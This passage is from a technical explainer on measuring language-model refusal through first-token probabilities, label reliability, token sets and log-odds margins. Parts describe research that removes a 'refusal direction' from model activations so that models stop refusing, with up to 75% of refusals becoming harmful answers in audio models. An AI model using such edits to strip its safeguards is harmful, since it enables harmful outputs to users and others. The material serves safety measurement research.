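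A frequency of zero is also uncertain. If none of 10 replies refuses, the true refusal probability could still be as high as 26% (a higher probability would produce this result less than 5% of the time). If none of 100 replies refuses, the upper limit is 3%.

Ten replies per prompt are enough when the researcher only needs an average over many prompts. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) sampled ten replies per prompt at temperature 1 to measure how single words affect refusal. When they added an unrelated harm word to the end of 321 harmful prompts, Qwen3.5-4B's average refusal rate rose by 30 points. Sampling ten replies contributes at most 0.158 / √321, or about 0.9 points, to the standard error of that average. For a single prompt, the standard error can be as high as 0.158, or about 16 points, so the same data would be much weaker evidence about any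 one prompt.

### How reliable the labels are

Even with unlimited replies, a researcher needs a reliable way to label them. The easiest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Howard and colleagues built long lists of refusal openings, including some collected separately for each model, and checked greedy replies against them. They compared the resulting labels with the majority vote of three language-model classifiers: WildGuard, Shieldstral-3B and Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen. The lists missed 2.5% of the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% of those of Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the missed replies deflected the request, objected to it or used unlisted refusal wording.

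The result for Qwen is surprising because nearly all the refusals counted earlier began with the same words. But those refusals were all replies to harmful prompts from one collection, JailbreakBench. In the full test, Qwen refused over 1,100 prompts, including many from XSTest, which pairs safe requests that look dangerous with unsafe ones. Coverage measured on one set of plainly harmful requests can therefore greatly overstate coverage on another set.

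Classifiers can recognize refusals that don't use a fixed phrase. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard to label replies to requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or missing information. When information is missing, a model might ask for clarification instead of declining. With a broader definition of refusal, "I can't" covers a smaller share of refusals, even if the model's replies stay the same.

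Zhang and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a sentence saying the assistant could not, would not or was not allowed to do what the user asked. This included replies that declined and then provided the material anyway, but not replies that changed the subject without declining. The table compares the reliability of these and other labels.

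| Comparison | Replies | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-classifier panel and human majority (Howard and colleagues) | 50 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| WildGuard alone and human majority (same study) | 50 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Pairs of human annotators (same study) | 50 | 82–90% | 0.63–0.79 |
| GuardReasoner-8B, a safety classifier, and human labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,250 | 95.1% | 0.90 |
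| Language-model and human labels (*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*) | 100 | – | 0.93 |
| Language models judging explicit refusal (Zhang and colleagues) | Two sets from one model | – | At least 0.96 |

Judges' labels agree most when the judges are language models applying the narrow definition, but agreement doesn't show that they measure the right thing. Labels for explicit refusal depend on a reply's wording, which a phrase score also measures. The score could therefore match these labels closely and still be a poor guide to whether the user got what they asked for.

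The panel agreed with the human majority less often than one of its own members did, but only by three replies out of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's agreement runs from 78.6 to 95.7%. In all five disagreements, the panel called the reply a refusal and most annotators did not. Two of these replies were about fictional subjects, such as the medical records of Sherlock Holmes. The panel had labelled 25 of the sampled replies as refusals, so one in five of those labels was wrong by the human standard.

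Label errors limit the AUROC that any score can reach. Suppose a score ranks every true refusal above every true answer, but 20% of the replies labelled as refusals are really answers. If the mislabelled answers score like any others, they will outrank a correctly labelled answer half the time. The measured AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The real limit is probably higher, because replies that annotators disagree on are likely to score closer to refusals.

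### When the label and the score share an error

Labeling replies by searching for "I cannot" is a circular way to test a score based on "I", because every reply that matches the phrase begins with the scored token. A refusal that begins with "Sorry" gets a low score and the label "complied", so the comparison counts it as agreement even though both are wrong.

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, beginning 40 refusals with "I cannot" and 10 with "Sorry", and answers the other 50 with "Sure". Assume the probability of "I" is close to 1 for the 40 prompts and the same tiny value for the other 60. If phrase matching labels only the "I cannot" replies as refusals, the AUROC is 1 and coverage appears to be 100%. With correct labels, the AUROC is 0.9 and coverage is 80%, because the 10 "Sorry" refusals score no higher than the answers. Phrase matching would still detect high scores on compliant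 replies. If some answers began with "I'd be happy to", they would have high scores and the label "complied", so the AUROC would fall.

Agreement can still be circular when a classifier replaces phrase matching. Howard and colleagues used WildGuard to find and filter the refusal openings in their lists, and WildGuard was also one of the three classifiers whose votes decided whether the lists had worked. The other two classifiers limit the problem, but refusal wording that WildGuard misses is still less likely to appear in the lists or the labels. A researcher can check for such errors by reading a random sample of the replies that both the lists and the classifiers mark as compliant.

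### Testing "I can't" on Llama-3.2-3B

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides a less circular test of a phrase score, because a reply could count as a refusal without containing a particular phrase. The researchers generated full replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. A language model and human reviewers sorted the replies into four types of refusal and five types of compliance. Llama refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, 3,516 in total.

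The score was the log of the combined probability of the two apostrophe variants of "I can't". The researchers report that the phrase accounts for about 88% of refusals and that the score has an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. That is well above chance, but a randomly chosen answered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen refused one almost a quarter of the time. Other models can give very different results, with the AUROC of a first-token logit gap ranging from 0.66 to 0.98 across four open models.

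An AUROC of 0.764 is surprisingly low for a phrase with 88% coverage. A cruder measure would be 1 if the actual reply begins with "I can't" and 0 otherwise. If 88% of refusals and no compliant replies began that way, its AUROC would be 0.88 + 0.12 / 2 = 0.94. It would fall to 0.764 only if about 35% of compliant replies also began with "I can't". The crude measure has the advantage of being based on the actual reply, but this advantage is small if the model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way. Low purity, replies that contain the phrase later on, or a problem with how the researchers read the score could each help explain the gap.

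A second comparison in the same paper looks better for the score. The researchers fine-tuned the model on up to 200 examples and measured the average probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts. They also had a language model label the first 30 tokens of replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The figures below for harmless prompts follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Model | Harmful: average P("I can't") | Harmful: labelled refusals | Harmless: average P("I can't") | Harmless: labelled refusals |
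|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.1% | 74% | 0.6% | 4% |
| All 200 examples | 98.3% | 97% | 29.7% | 38% |
| Examples removed by a numerical rule | 94.2% | 96% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Examples removed after human review | 94.2% | 96% | 20.8% | 28% |

The score and the labels put the four models in the same order on both kinds of prompt, but the changes they measure differ in size. On harmful prompts, training on all 200 examples raised the score by 35 points and the labelled refusal rate by 23. Part of the extra increase in the score may come from a change of wording, since the refusals in the training data opened with the scored phrase. On harmless prompts, the labelled rate rose by 34 points and the score by 29. With only 100 prompts of each kind, these differences are uncertain. The test is also partly circular, because the judge saw only the opening of each reply and had to guess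 whether the rest would refuse.

The average of 63.1% is hard to reconcile with the cut-off near −28 between refused and answered prompts. The researchers applied that cut-off to the log-probability predicted by a regression on 75 features of the model's internal activations. In the three main experiments, the cut-offs were −27.95, −25.71 and −28.17. The researchers take these values to mean that the phrase has a low log-probability even when the model refuses.

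That explanation can't hold for most harmful prompts if the average probability is 63.1%. At least 59% of the prompts must have a probability above 0.1 to produce that average, even if all of those have a probability of 1. A probability of 0.1 has a log-probability of −2.3, far above −28. A value as low as −28 also doesn't fit a phrase that opens most refusals, because greedy decoding would rarely produce such an unlikely phrase.

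The regression probably didn't cause the whole gap. It classified only 64 to 70% of test prompts correctly, but fitting it to values near zero should not produce typical predictions near −28. The method also penalizes large coefficients and has no constant term, which tends to pull predictions towards zero. An excess of refused or answered prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since the cut-off was still −25.71 when the two groups were equal in size. Judging from the published numbers, the log-probabilities used to fit the regression were therefore probably very low themselves, which would mean that the researchers computed them differently from the probabilities behind the 63.1% average.

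The researchers may have read the score at a different position from where the decoded replies begin. They describe appending "I can't" to "the formatted prompt" and reading the probabilities at the three token positions. If that prompt lacked the markers that open the assistant's turn, the model would give most of the probability to those markers and very little to "I". The markers were present when the researchers recorded the internal features, so they would have to be missing only from the scoring step. Counting positions from the end of the text could also have selected the wrong tokens, because the researchers padded the end of shorter prompts. Either mistake could also have lowered the AUROC of 0.764 if that figure came from the same log-probabilities. Recomputing the score for a few prompts whose replies begin with "I can't" would test both explanations.

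## Choosing the opening words that count as refusal

To compute a first-token score, a researcher has to decide which opening tokens count as refusal. The choice can range from the single token "I" to a learned weight for every token in the vocabulary. It has to suit the model, because different models start their refusals with different tokens.

### The refusal metric and its token sets

Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model they studied began its refusals with one of a few characteristic phrases. For each family of models, they picked the tokens most likely to start those phrases. They added up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the reply and used the log-odds of that total as their refusal metric.

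| Model family | Refusal tokens | Phrases behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | "I", "As" | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Gemma | "I" | "I cannot" |
| Yi Chat | "I" | "I'm sorry" |
| Llama 2 Chat | "I" | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 Instruct | "I" | "I cannot" |

The word "I" has a different token ID in each model family's vocabulary. For example, it is 306 in Llama 2 and 40 in Llama 3. The paper gives Gemma's "I" as 235285 in its list of sets but 234285 in a figure caption, so anyone reusing these IDs should first convert them back into text to check them.

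Arditi and colleagues supported their choice of "I" for Gemma by averaging Gemma 2B's next-token probabilities over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The log-odds of "I" separated the two groups. This is easier than separating refused prompts from answered ones, since many harmful prompts can be recognized by their subject.

A small token set also creates a risk when researchers use the score to choose between edits to a model. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's internal activations whose removal would stop refusals, preferring those that gave harmful prompts a low average score. An edit could lower the score just by stopping the model from writing "I" or "As", without making it more likely to help. They therefore excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, which are closest to the output, and checked the final edits on full replies.

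### How well "I" picks out refusals

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measured how selective these tokens are in two newer models. The researchers removed the answer options from the 3,668 questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They sampled ten replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eight from Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.7, then identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The last row of the table follows from the other figures.

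| | Llama-3.1-8B: "I" | Qwen3-8B: "I" or "As" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,713 | 375 |
| Refusals starting with the set | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Other replies | 32,967 | 28,969 |
| Other replies starting with the set | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Purity | 87% | 60% |

For Llama, about 3,694 refusals and 560 other replies began with "I", so the purity is 3,694 / 4,254, or 87%. For Qwen, it is 354 / 586, or 60%.

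Qwen's set has lower purity only because Qwen refused less often. If c is the set's coverage, f is the share of other replies that start with the set and r is the refusal rate, then

purity = c × r / [c × r + f × (1 − r)].

Llama refused in 10.1% of its replies and Qwen in 1.3%. The table below keeps each model's c and f fixed and changes only the refusal rate.

| Refusal rate | Purity for Llama | Purity for Qwen |
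|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 87% | 93% |
| 1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 11% |

At the same refusal rate, a reply that starts with a word from Qwen's set is more likely to be a refusal than one that starts with a word from Llama's. But when refusals are rare enough, even a few ordinary answers that begin with "I" outnumber them. This weakens one of the main arguments for the score, that a forward pass can detect a refusal too rare to show up in a batch of samples. If one reply in 200 were a refusal, only about 23% of Llama's replies beginning with "I" would be refusals, so a small probability on "I" would be poor evidence that the model ever refuses.

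Low purity also makes the average score too high. About 11.6% of Llama's replies began with "I", compared with a refusal rate of 10.1%. For Qwen, the figures were 2.0% and 1.3%, so counting every reply that began with "I" as a refusal would overstate Qwen's refusal rate by more than half.

The labels make these figures uncertain. Searching for "I cannot" favours refusals that begin with "I", so the coverage of 99.5% is probably too high. Purity could be too low, because some of the other replies that began with "I" may have been refusals worded in ways the search missed, such as "I'm not able to". There were only about 800 of these other replies across the two models, so someone could read them all. Qwen's figures are also uncertain because its 375 refusals could come from as few as 47 questions, at eight replies per question.

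The number of false matches also depends on the type of prompt. WMDP's questions are factual, and 59% of Llama's other replies began with "The" or "To". Users who ask for advice or a favour are more likely to get "I'd be happy to", so ordinary chat would probably produce more false matches.

### From single tokens to learned weights

Hu and colleagues had compared first-token scores with sampled replies two years earlier. They gave Llama 2 the first 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts in ToxicChat's test set, and counted a reply as a refusal if it started with one of several keywords. They compared how often the model refused in 100 replies with scores based on "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I".

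When the score for "Sorry" and the refusal frequency were each split at the median, they agreed on 86% of prompts: both were high on 43% and both were low on 43%. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is 0.72.

That is compatible with the weak correlation between the frequency and the logit of "Sorry", because a median split depends only on which half each prompt falls in. The logit can also keep rising or falling after the sampled frequency has reached 100% or 0%. Another problem with raw logits is that adding the same number to all of them raises the logit of "Sorry" without changing any probability. Hu and colleagues used logits anyway because they detected toxic prompts better than probabilities did.

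| Measure | Best accuracy | Toxic prompts caught, 10% false alarms | Toxic prompts caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal frequency in 100 replies | 80.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 45% | 13% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% |

This table cannot show which token best measures refusal, because its labels record whether the prompt was toxic, not whether Llama 2 refused it.

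Hu and colleagues then learned from data which tokens to use. They computed the log-odds of every token in the vocabulary and trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. A penalty on large weights kept most of them close to zero. They measured average precision, the share of flagged prompts that are toxic, averaged over different cut-offs. On the full ToxicChat test set, the classifier scored 91%, against 54% for the logit of "Cannot" and about 7% for guessing. Its score fell to 36.5% when they used plain probabilities instead of logarithms, probably because much of the information lies in tokens with tiny probabilities.

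The learned weights varied greatly with the training data. For each listed token, the table shows the percentage of tokens that had a larger weight, so a low percentage means the classifier treated the token as a strong sign of toxicity. Percentages between 15 and 85% usually mean a weight close to zero. LMSYS-Chat-1M is another collection of real user conversations.

| Token | 10 ToxicChat prompts | All ToxicChat training prompts | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
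|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.3% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| "Sorry" | 6.8% | 80.4% | 2.4% |
| "Cannot" | 23.5% | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| "Unable" | 38.7% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| "Sure" | 93.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% |

"Sorry" was among the strongest signs of toxicity in one collection and had almost no weight in the other. It may still have been informative in both, because when several tokens become more likely together, the penalty used to train the classifier tends to keep one and discard the rest. The weights are therefore a poor guide to which words open refusals, even if the classifier as a whole works well. The classifier also worked less well on new data. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the version trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M caught 67% of toxic prompts in that collection, while the version trained on ToxicChat caught 31% of them.

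Such a classifier may detect toxic prompts without relying on signs of refusal. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to refuse anything, but a classifier built on its first-token distribution had an average precision of 63%, higher than that of the "Cannot" logit in Llama 2. The classifier presumably learned to recognize toxic prompts by their subject or style, which affected GPT-2's next-token probabilities.

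First-token distributions also contain information about refusal. Kainan and Zychlinski asked three small chat models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that prohibited it. The prohibition moved the first-token log-probabilities closer to those for harmful requests. Harmless requests that the models couldn't carry out, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence attached, had log-probabilities close to those too. This suggests that learned weights could measure refusal if researchers trained them on labels from the decoded responses instead of on the type of prompt.

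### Building a set

Writing a list by hand is the quickest method, and it lets researchers use the same list for every model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* does this to keep its results comparable between models. But one list can capture very different shares of two models' refusals. The paper's list includes lower-case words such as "cannot" and "unable", which rarely open a reply, so "I" and "Sorry" probably contribute most of the total at that position. The researchers compared the list with 16 random sets of the same size. This comparison can show that the chosen tokens behave differently from random ones, but not whether the list is missing any openers. Hand-written lists can also include words that often begin answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which uses longer phrases, counts "No," as a refusal, although it also begins correct answers to many yes-or-no questions.

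*SDialog* instead averages the model's first-token probabilities over harmful and harmless requests and picks the token that stands out for the harmful ones. This doesn't require generating more than the first token of each reply, but it assumes that the model refuses the harmful requests.

A safer method is to sample full replies to one group of prompts, label them, and count how often each first token begins a refusal. Suppose a token has probability p and a share q of the replies that start with it are refusals. Leaving the token out of the refusal set misses p × q of refusal probability, while including it counts p × (1 − q) of non-refusal probability as refusal, so including it gives the smaller error if q is more than half.

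The tokens this rule selects depend on the prompts. If Llama-3.1-8B refused only 1% of them, 37% of replies beginning with "I" would be refusals, and the rule would exclude the token that starts nearly every refusal. The prompts used to build the set should therefore resemble the ones the researcher plans to score. The researcher can then estimate coverage and purity on a separate group of prompts, preferably from a different collection.

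A small sample of refusals can miss rare openers. An opener that begins 1% of refusals has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. A sample of about 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

Two invented prompts, A and B, illustrate what a better set of opening words can and cannot fix. In this example, the model refuses A 70% of the time and B 40% of the time, and no compliant reply starts with "Sorry" or "As".

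| Refusal set | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "I", "Sorry" | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| "I", "Sorry", "As" | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "Sorry", "As" | 0.15 | 0 |
| True refusal probability | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Adding "Sorry" and "As" makes the score for A exactly right and puts the prompts in the correct order. The score for B is still 0.15 too high because it counts replies that begin "I'd be happy to". Its log-odds are 0.20 instead of −0.41, so a cut-off at zero would count B as refused even though the model usually answers it. Dropping "I" removes this error, but the score then leaves out every refusal of B and most refusals of A.

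Weighting a token is a compromise between including it and leaving it out. Across both prompts, 86% of the replies that start with "I" are refusals (0.95 / 1.10). Multiplying the probability of "I" by 0.86 gives scores of 0.625 for A and 0.475 for B. Their average matches the true average of 0.55, but the gap between them is still 0.15 when it should be 0.30. No weight on "I" can correct this, because "I" has the same probability after both prompts and the difference appears only in the next token.

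### Why a set goes out of date

New versions of a model often word refusals differently. The original Qwen Chat models began with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that Qwen2.5-7B still favoured "I'm sorry, but I", but Qwen3-8B's most common refusals begin with "I cannot", "I can't" or "As a language model". The set "I" and "As" suits all three generations, whereas a score based on "I'm sorry" would miss most of Qwen3-8B's refusals. Llama's wording also changed, from "I cannot" in Llama 2 and Llama 3 to "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* scored "I can't" for that model.

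A token as general as "I" therefore stays useful longer than a phrase, though its purity is lower. "Sorry" may have higher purity, but it becomes less useful when the wording of refusals changes, as it did when apologies nearly disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals between 2024 and 2026.

A set of opening words made for one language usually fails in another. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) built a separate set for each model and language from the first tokens that were common in refusals of harmful requests but not in replies to harmless ones. Many were words for "I", such as "Ich" in German, "Я" in Russian and "我" in Chinese, while Japanese refusals often began with "申し訳", the start of an apology. Like the English "I", these pronouns are weak evidence of refusal because they can also begin an offer of help. A model may also refuse in English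 when the user writes in another language, which is a reason to include both languages, as *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* does for Swahili.

Fine-tuning can change how a model begins its refusals, and so make a set of opening words obsolete without a new model release. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned several base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the data, each refusal opened with a stock statement and then gave a reason. Another version kept only the reason. When asked how to blow up a house, Llama-3.1-8B began "I'm sorry, but I cannot" after training on the first version and "It is highly illegal and dangerous" after training on the second.

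Both versions of Llama complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. A score based on "I" would probably capture most refusals by the first version and few by the second, so the second would wrongly appear far more compliant. A longer list of opening words would help only partly, because the second version spread its probability more widely over possible first tokens after harmful prompts, and any short list would probably capture less of it.

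On other prompts, some of the fall in the score would reflect a real drop in refusals. The first version complied with 39% of XSTest's safe requests, which only look dangerous, and the second complied with 71%. If the probability of "I" fell on these requests, a researcher couldn't tell from the score how much of the fall came from fewer refusals and how much from new wording.

Kim and Kim also tried adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every refusal that gave only a reason. The resulting model again complied with 2% of AdvBench requests. If it copied the training data, its refusals began with "Thank", which few people would put on a list of refusal tokens. Anyone who counted the first tokens of labelled refusals would find it.

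### Training the model to use one refusal token

Developers can avoid choosing openers by teaching the model a special token for refusal. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added a "refuse" token to the start of every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token to the start of every other reply. "I can't", "Sorry" and "It is illegal" then all follow the refuse token, so they no longer compete for probability at the first position. The refuse token's probability becomes the score, and developers can change how often the model refuses by changing the cut-off for producing that token.

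They trained Llama 3 8B this way and tested it on CoCoNot, which contains 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. A language model then judged the replies.

| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond | 46 | 277 |

The refuse token had a purity of 97% and a coverage of 96%, and kappa between token and judge was 0.85. The purity is high partly because most of these requests called for a refusal. The refuse token also began 9.5% of the replies judged to be answers, so if refusals made up 10% of replies and the error rates stayed the same, purity would be about 53%. The corresponding figure to that 9.5% for "I" in the WMDP test was 1.7%. This difference doesn't show that the trained token is worse than "I", because CoCoNot's acceptable requests closely resemble unacceptable ones, and the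 WMDP labels favoured "I".

Some of the 29 mismatches may also be errors by the judge. Many were replies to questions about the model's own opinions or feelings. In one, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal opinion on climate change, then summarized the scientific consensus. When Jain and colleagues checked 150 replies from a model trained without refusal data, they found that the judge had mislabelled 13. Twelve of those were qualified answers that the judge labelled as responses but that counted as refusals under the test's rules.

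The trained token also doesn't give an accurate probability of refusal. Jain and colleagues measured an expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed refusal rates, of 0.27. Dividing the logits by 2 before the softmax reduced this to 0.23. The token did make refusals somewhat more consistent. When the researchers sampled five replies to each request, all five were of the same type for 87% of requests, against 81% for a model trained without the token.

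Competition returns if developers use several refusal tokens. Jain and colleagues trained another model with five, one for each reason to refuse, such as safety or missing information. A question about which stocks to buy could fit several of these categories, so the probability of refusing it can be split among their tokens. One of the rules they tried for deciding when to refuse therefore adds up the five probabilities, as a researcher would with ordinary opening words.

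The results also depend on the training examples. When trained without examples of acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones, the model with a single refusal token wrongly refused 33% of CoCoNot's acceptable requests. With about one such example for every ten refusals, the figure fell to 13%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised it to 23%, but the model also refused more of the requests it should refuse.

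The main limitation for measurement is that an existing model has no such token, and adding one requires more training, which can change how often the model refuses. When the training data included acceptable requests that resembled ones the model should refuse, the model wrongly refused 18% of CoCoNot's acceptable requests if trained without the token and 13% if trained with it. The token's probability therefore describes the retrained model, and a researcher studying the original still has to choose among its ordinary opening words.

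## Scoring compliance and the probability neither set claims

Besides choosing a refusal set, the researcher has to decide whether to compare its probability with that of everything else the model might write, a list of compliant openers, or a single word such as "Sure". These comparisons can give quite different results because compliant replies open in far more ways than refusals do.

### Why compliance is harder to list

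A refusal can start the same way whatever the user asked for, but an answer often starts with content specific to the request. A translation opens with the first word of the translated sentence, and a program opens with code. Asked for the capital of France, a model may begin "The capital of France is". It starts with "Sure" or "Here" only if it introduces the answer before giving it.

*SDialog* reports that Llama-3 8B's first-token probability averaged 0.95 for "I" on harmful requests and 0.26 for "Here" on harmless ones. A refusal set containing only "I" therefore leaves out 0.05 of the probability on average, while a compliance set containing only "Here" leaves out 0.74. Adding a second token to the compliance set could raise its average total to at most 0.52, since no other token averaged more than "Here".

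The best list also depends on the prompts. On the WMDP questions, most of Llama-3.1-8B's answers began with "The" or "To". Adding "The" to the compliance set would capture many of them, but it would also count a refusal such as "The request involves an illegal act" as compliance.

### Three definitions of compliance

In this invented example, the refusal set R contains "I", "Sorry" and "As", and the compliance set C contains "Sure" and "Here". Prompt A has P(R) = 0.70 and P(C) = 0.15, and prompt B has P(R) = 0.55 and P(C) = 0.35. The table compares three scores with the true log-odds of refusal.

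| What counts as compliance | Formula | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside R | log P(R) − log (1 − P(R)) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| The named set C | log P(R) − log P(C) | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| The fixed string "Sure" | log P(R) − log P("Sure") | 2.64 | 0.45 |
| True log-odds | log P(refuse) − log P(comply) | 0.85 | −0.41 |

Counting everything outside R as compliance gives the log-odds score of Arditi and colleagues. It needs no compliance list, and it is exactly right for A, where R contains every refusing opener and nothing else. But it wrongly counts a refusal with an unlisted opener as compliance.

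Scoring compliance with a named set of openers gives the two-set margin, which ignores any opener outside both sets. The margin cannot be lower than the log-odds score, because P(C) cannot exceed 1 − P(R). A short compliance list therefore makes a model look more likely to refuse. Suppose that after the question about France a model gives "The" a probability of 0.98, the refusal opener "I" 0.004, and the compliance openers "Sure" and "Here" 0.001 in total. The margin is ln 4 = 1.39, which suggests a refusal, while the log-odds score of −5.5 correctly suggests an answer.

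A fixed string makes the score depend on whether that string suits the task. With "Here" in place of "Sure", A would score 1.95 and B's score would be infinite, because "Here" has zero probability after B. A real model never assigns exactly zero, but even a probability of 0.001 would give B a score of 6.3, far above A's, although the model refuses B less often than A.

### What the unclaimed mass allows a researcher to conclude

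The unclaimed mass is the probability of all openers in neither set:

U = 1 − P(R) − P(C).

It is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. If both sets are pure, meaning that every reply opening with a member of R refuses and every reply opening with a member of C complies, the unclaimed mass limits how wrong the score can be. The model refuses at least P(R) of the time. It complies at least P(C) of the time, so it cannot refuse more than 1 − P(C):

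P(R) ≤ P(refuse) ≤ 1 − P(C).

These limits differ by U. For A, they are 0.70 and 0.85, and the true value equals the lower limit. In the example about France, the limits would be 0.004 and 0.999, so the two sets provide almost no information about whether the model will refuse.

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether the model refuses more often than it complies. In the worst case for a verdict of refusal, all the unclaimed mass belongs to compliance. Refusal is still the majority if P(R) > P(C) + U, which rearranges to

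P(R) − P(C) > U.

A verdict of refusal or compliance is safe if the probability of that set, P(R) or P(C), is above one half. Since P(R), P(C) and U add up to 1, that probability is then greater than the other set's probability and U combined. The test by Wiegreffe and colleagues for multiple-choice answers uses the same reasoning.

For A, the gap between the sets is 0.55 and the unclaimed mass is 0.15, so a verdict of refusal is safe, and it is also correct. For B, the gap is 0.20 and the unclaimed mass is 0.10, so the test again supports refusal. But the model refuses B only 40% of the time, well below the 55% that the test treats as a lower limit. The limit fails because the refusal set includes "I", which also begins some responses that aren't refusals.

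A researcher who knows the purity of R for a prompt can correct the bound. If C is still pure, the refusal probability lies between purity × P(R) and purity × P(R) + U. For B, the purity of 0.73 gives limits of 0.40 and 0.50. In practice, a researcher usually knows only the average purity over many prompts. The average across A and B is 0.88, which would put B's refusal probability between 0.48 and 0.58, a range that still excludes the true value.

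### A two-set margin in audio models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) used a two-set margin to study models that accept spoken requests. Such a model joins a speech-processing component to an existing text model, and Foo and Lee wanted to know which of the two its refusals depend on. They turned 588 harmful prompts and 588 matched harmless ones into synthetic speech and found a direction in the model's activations that separated the two groups. They removed that direction at different places in the network and measured the change in the margin.

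They fixed both word lists before the experiments and used them for every model:

- Refusal: "I", "I'm", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "As", "Cannot", "No" and "Apolog".
- Compliance: "Sure", "Here", "Certainly", "Okay", "To", "Yes" and "Of".

Each entry appears with and without a leading space. The margin for a prompt x is

G(x) = log Σ e^z(t), summed over the refusal tokens, − log Σ e^z(t), summed over the compliance tokens.

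The log of a sum of exponentials is called a log-sum-exp. G equals log P(R) − log P(C) because the softmax divides both sums by the same total, which cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. The same subtraction removes information about the unclaimed mass, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same margin as 0.008 and 0.002, even though the unclaimed mass is zero in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

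To justify putting "I" on the refusal list, Foo and Lee checked replies from their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni. All 300 refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant replies began with "I". This is strong evidence for that model on those prompts, but with only 180 compliant replies, the true share beginning with "I" could still be about 1.7%, the same as the share found for Llama on the WMDP questions. The harmless prompts also came from templates, such as a question about how incident responders contain malware. Such questions call for an explanation, so replies to them are unlikely to begin with "I'd be happy to".

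Foo and Lee also compared the sign of G with labels for 180 full outputs from Qwen2.5-Omni. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 120 outputs from the unmodified model, and a classifier of harmful replies labelled 60 produced after the direction was removed.

| Outputs | Agreement between the sign of G and the label |
|---|---|
| All 180 | 81% (kappa 0.62) |
| The 60 from the modified model | 70% |
| Those with G above 3 or below −3 | 97% |

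These figures imply about 87% agreement for the unmodified model. That is lower than expected from the check of opening words, where "I" perfectly separated refusals from answers. Unclaimed mass could explain part of the gap. If an answer begins with an unlisted word such as "The", the sign of G depends on the small probabilities left for the two lists, and "I" may be more probable than "Sure" even though the model is very unlikely to write either. Comparing the unclaimed mass of correctly and incorrectly classified outputs would test this.

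Large margins were much more reliable than small ones. At G = 3, the refusal tokens are 20 times as probable as the compliance tokens, so moderate errors in either list are unlikely to change the sign of G. When G is near zero, a single missing opener can change it.

### Changing the margin without changing the reply

Removing the direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni's text model lowered the margin by 7.10, while removing it where the speech component connects to the text model lowered the margin by 0.013. Foo and Lee concluded that the margin depends mainly on the text model. However, the drop at layer 16 was only 1.79 when they found the direction using naturally worded safe prompts from XSTest instead of templated harmless prompts.

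They also tested whether lowering the margin made the models comply. The table shows the four models they tested on kinds of harm not used to find the direction. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

| Model | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Estimated margin after | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
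| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

The margin fell by a similar amount in all four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from none to three quarters, so controlling the margin was not enough to control behaviour.

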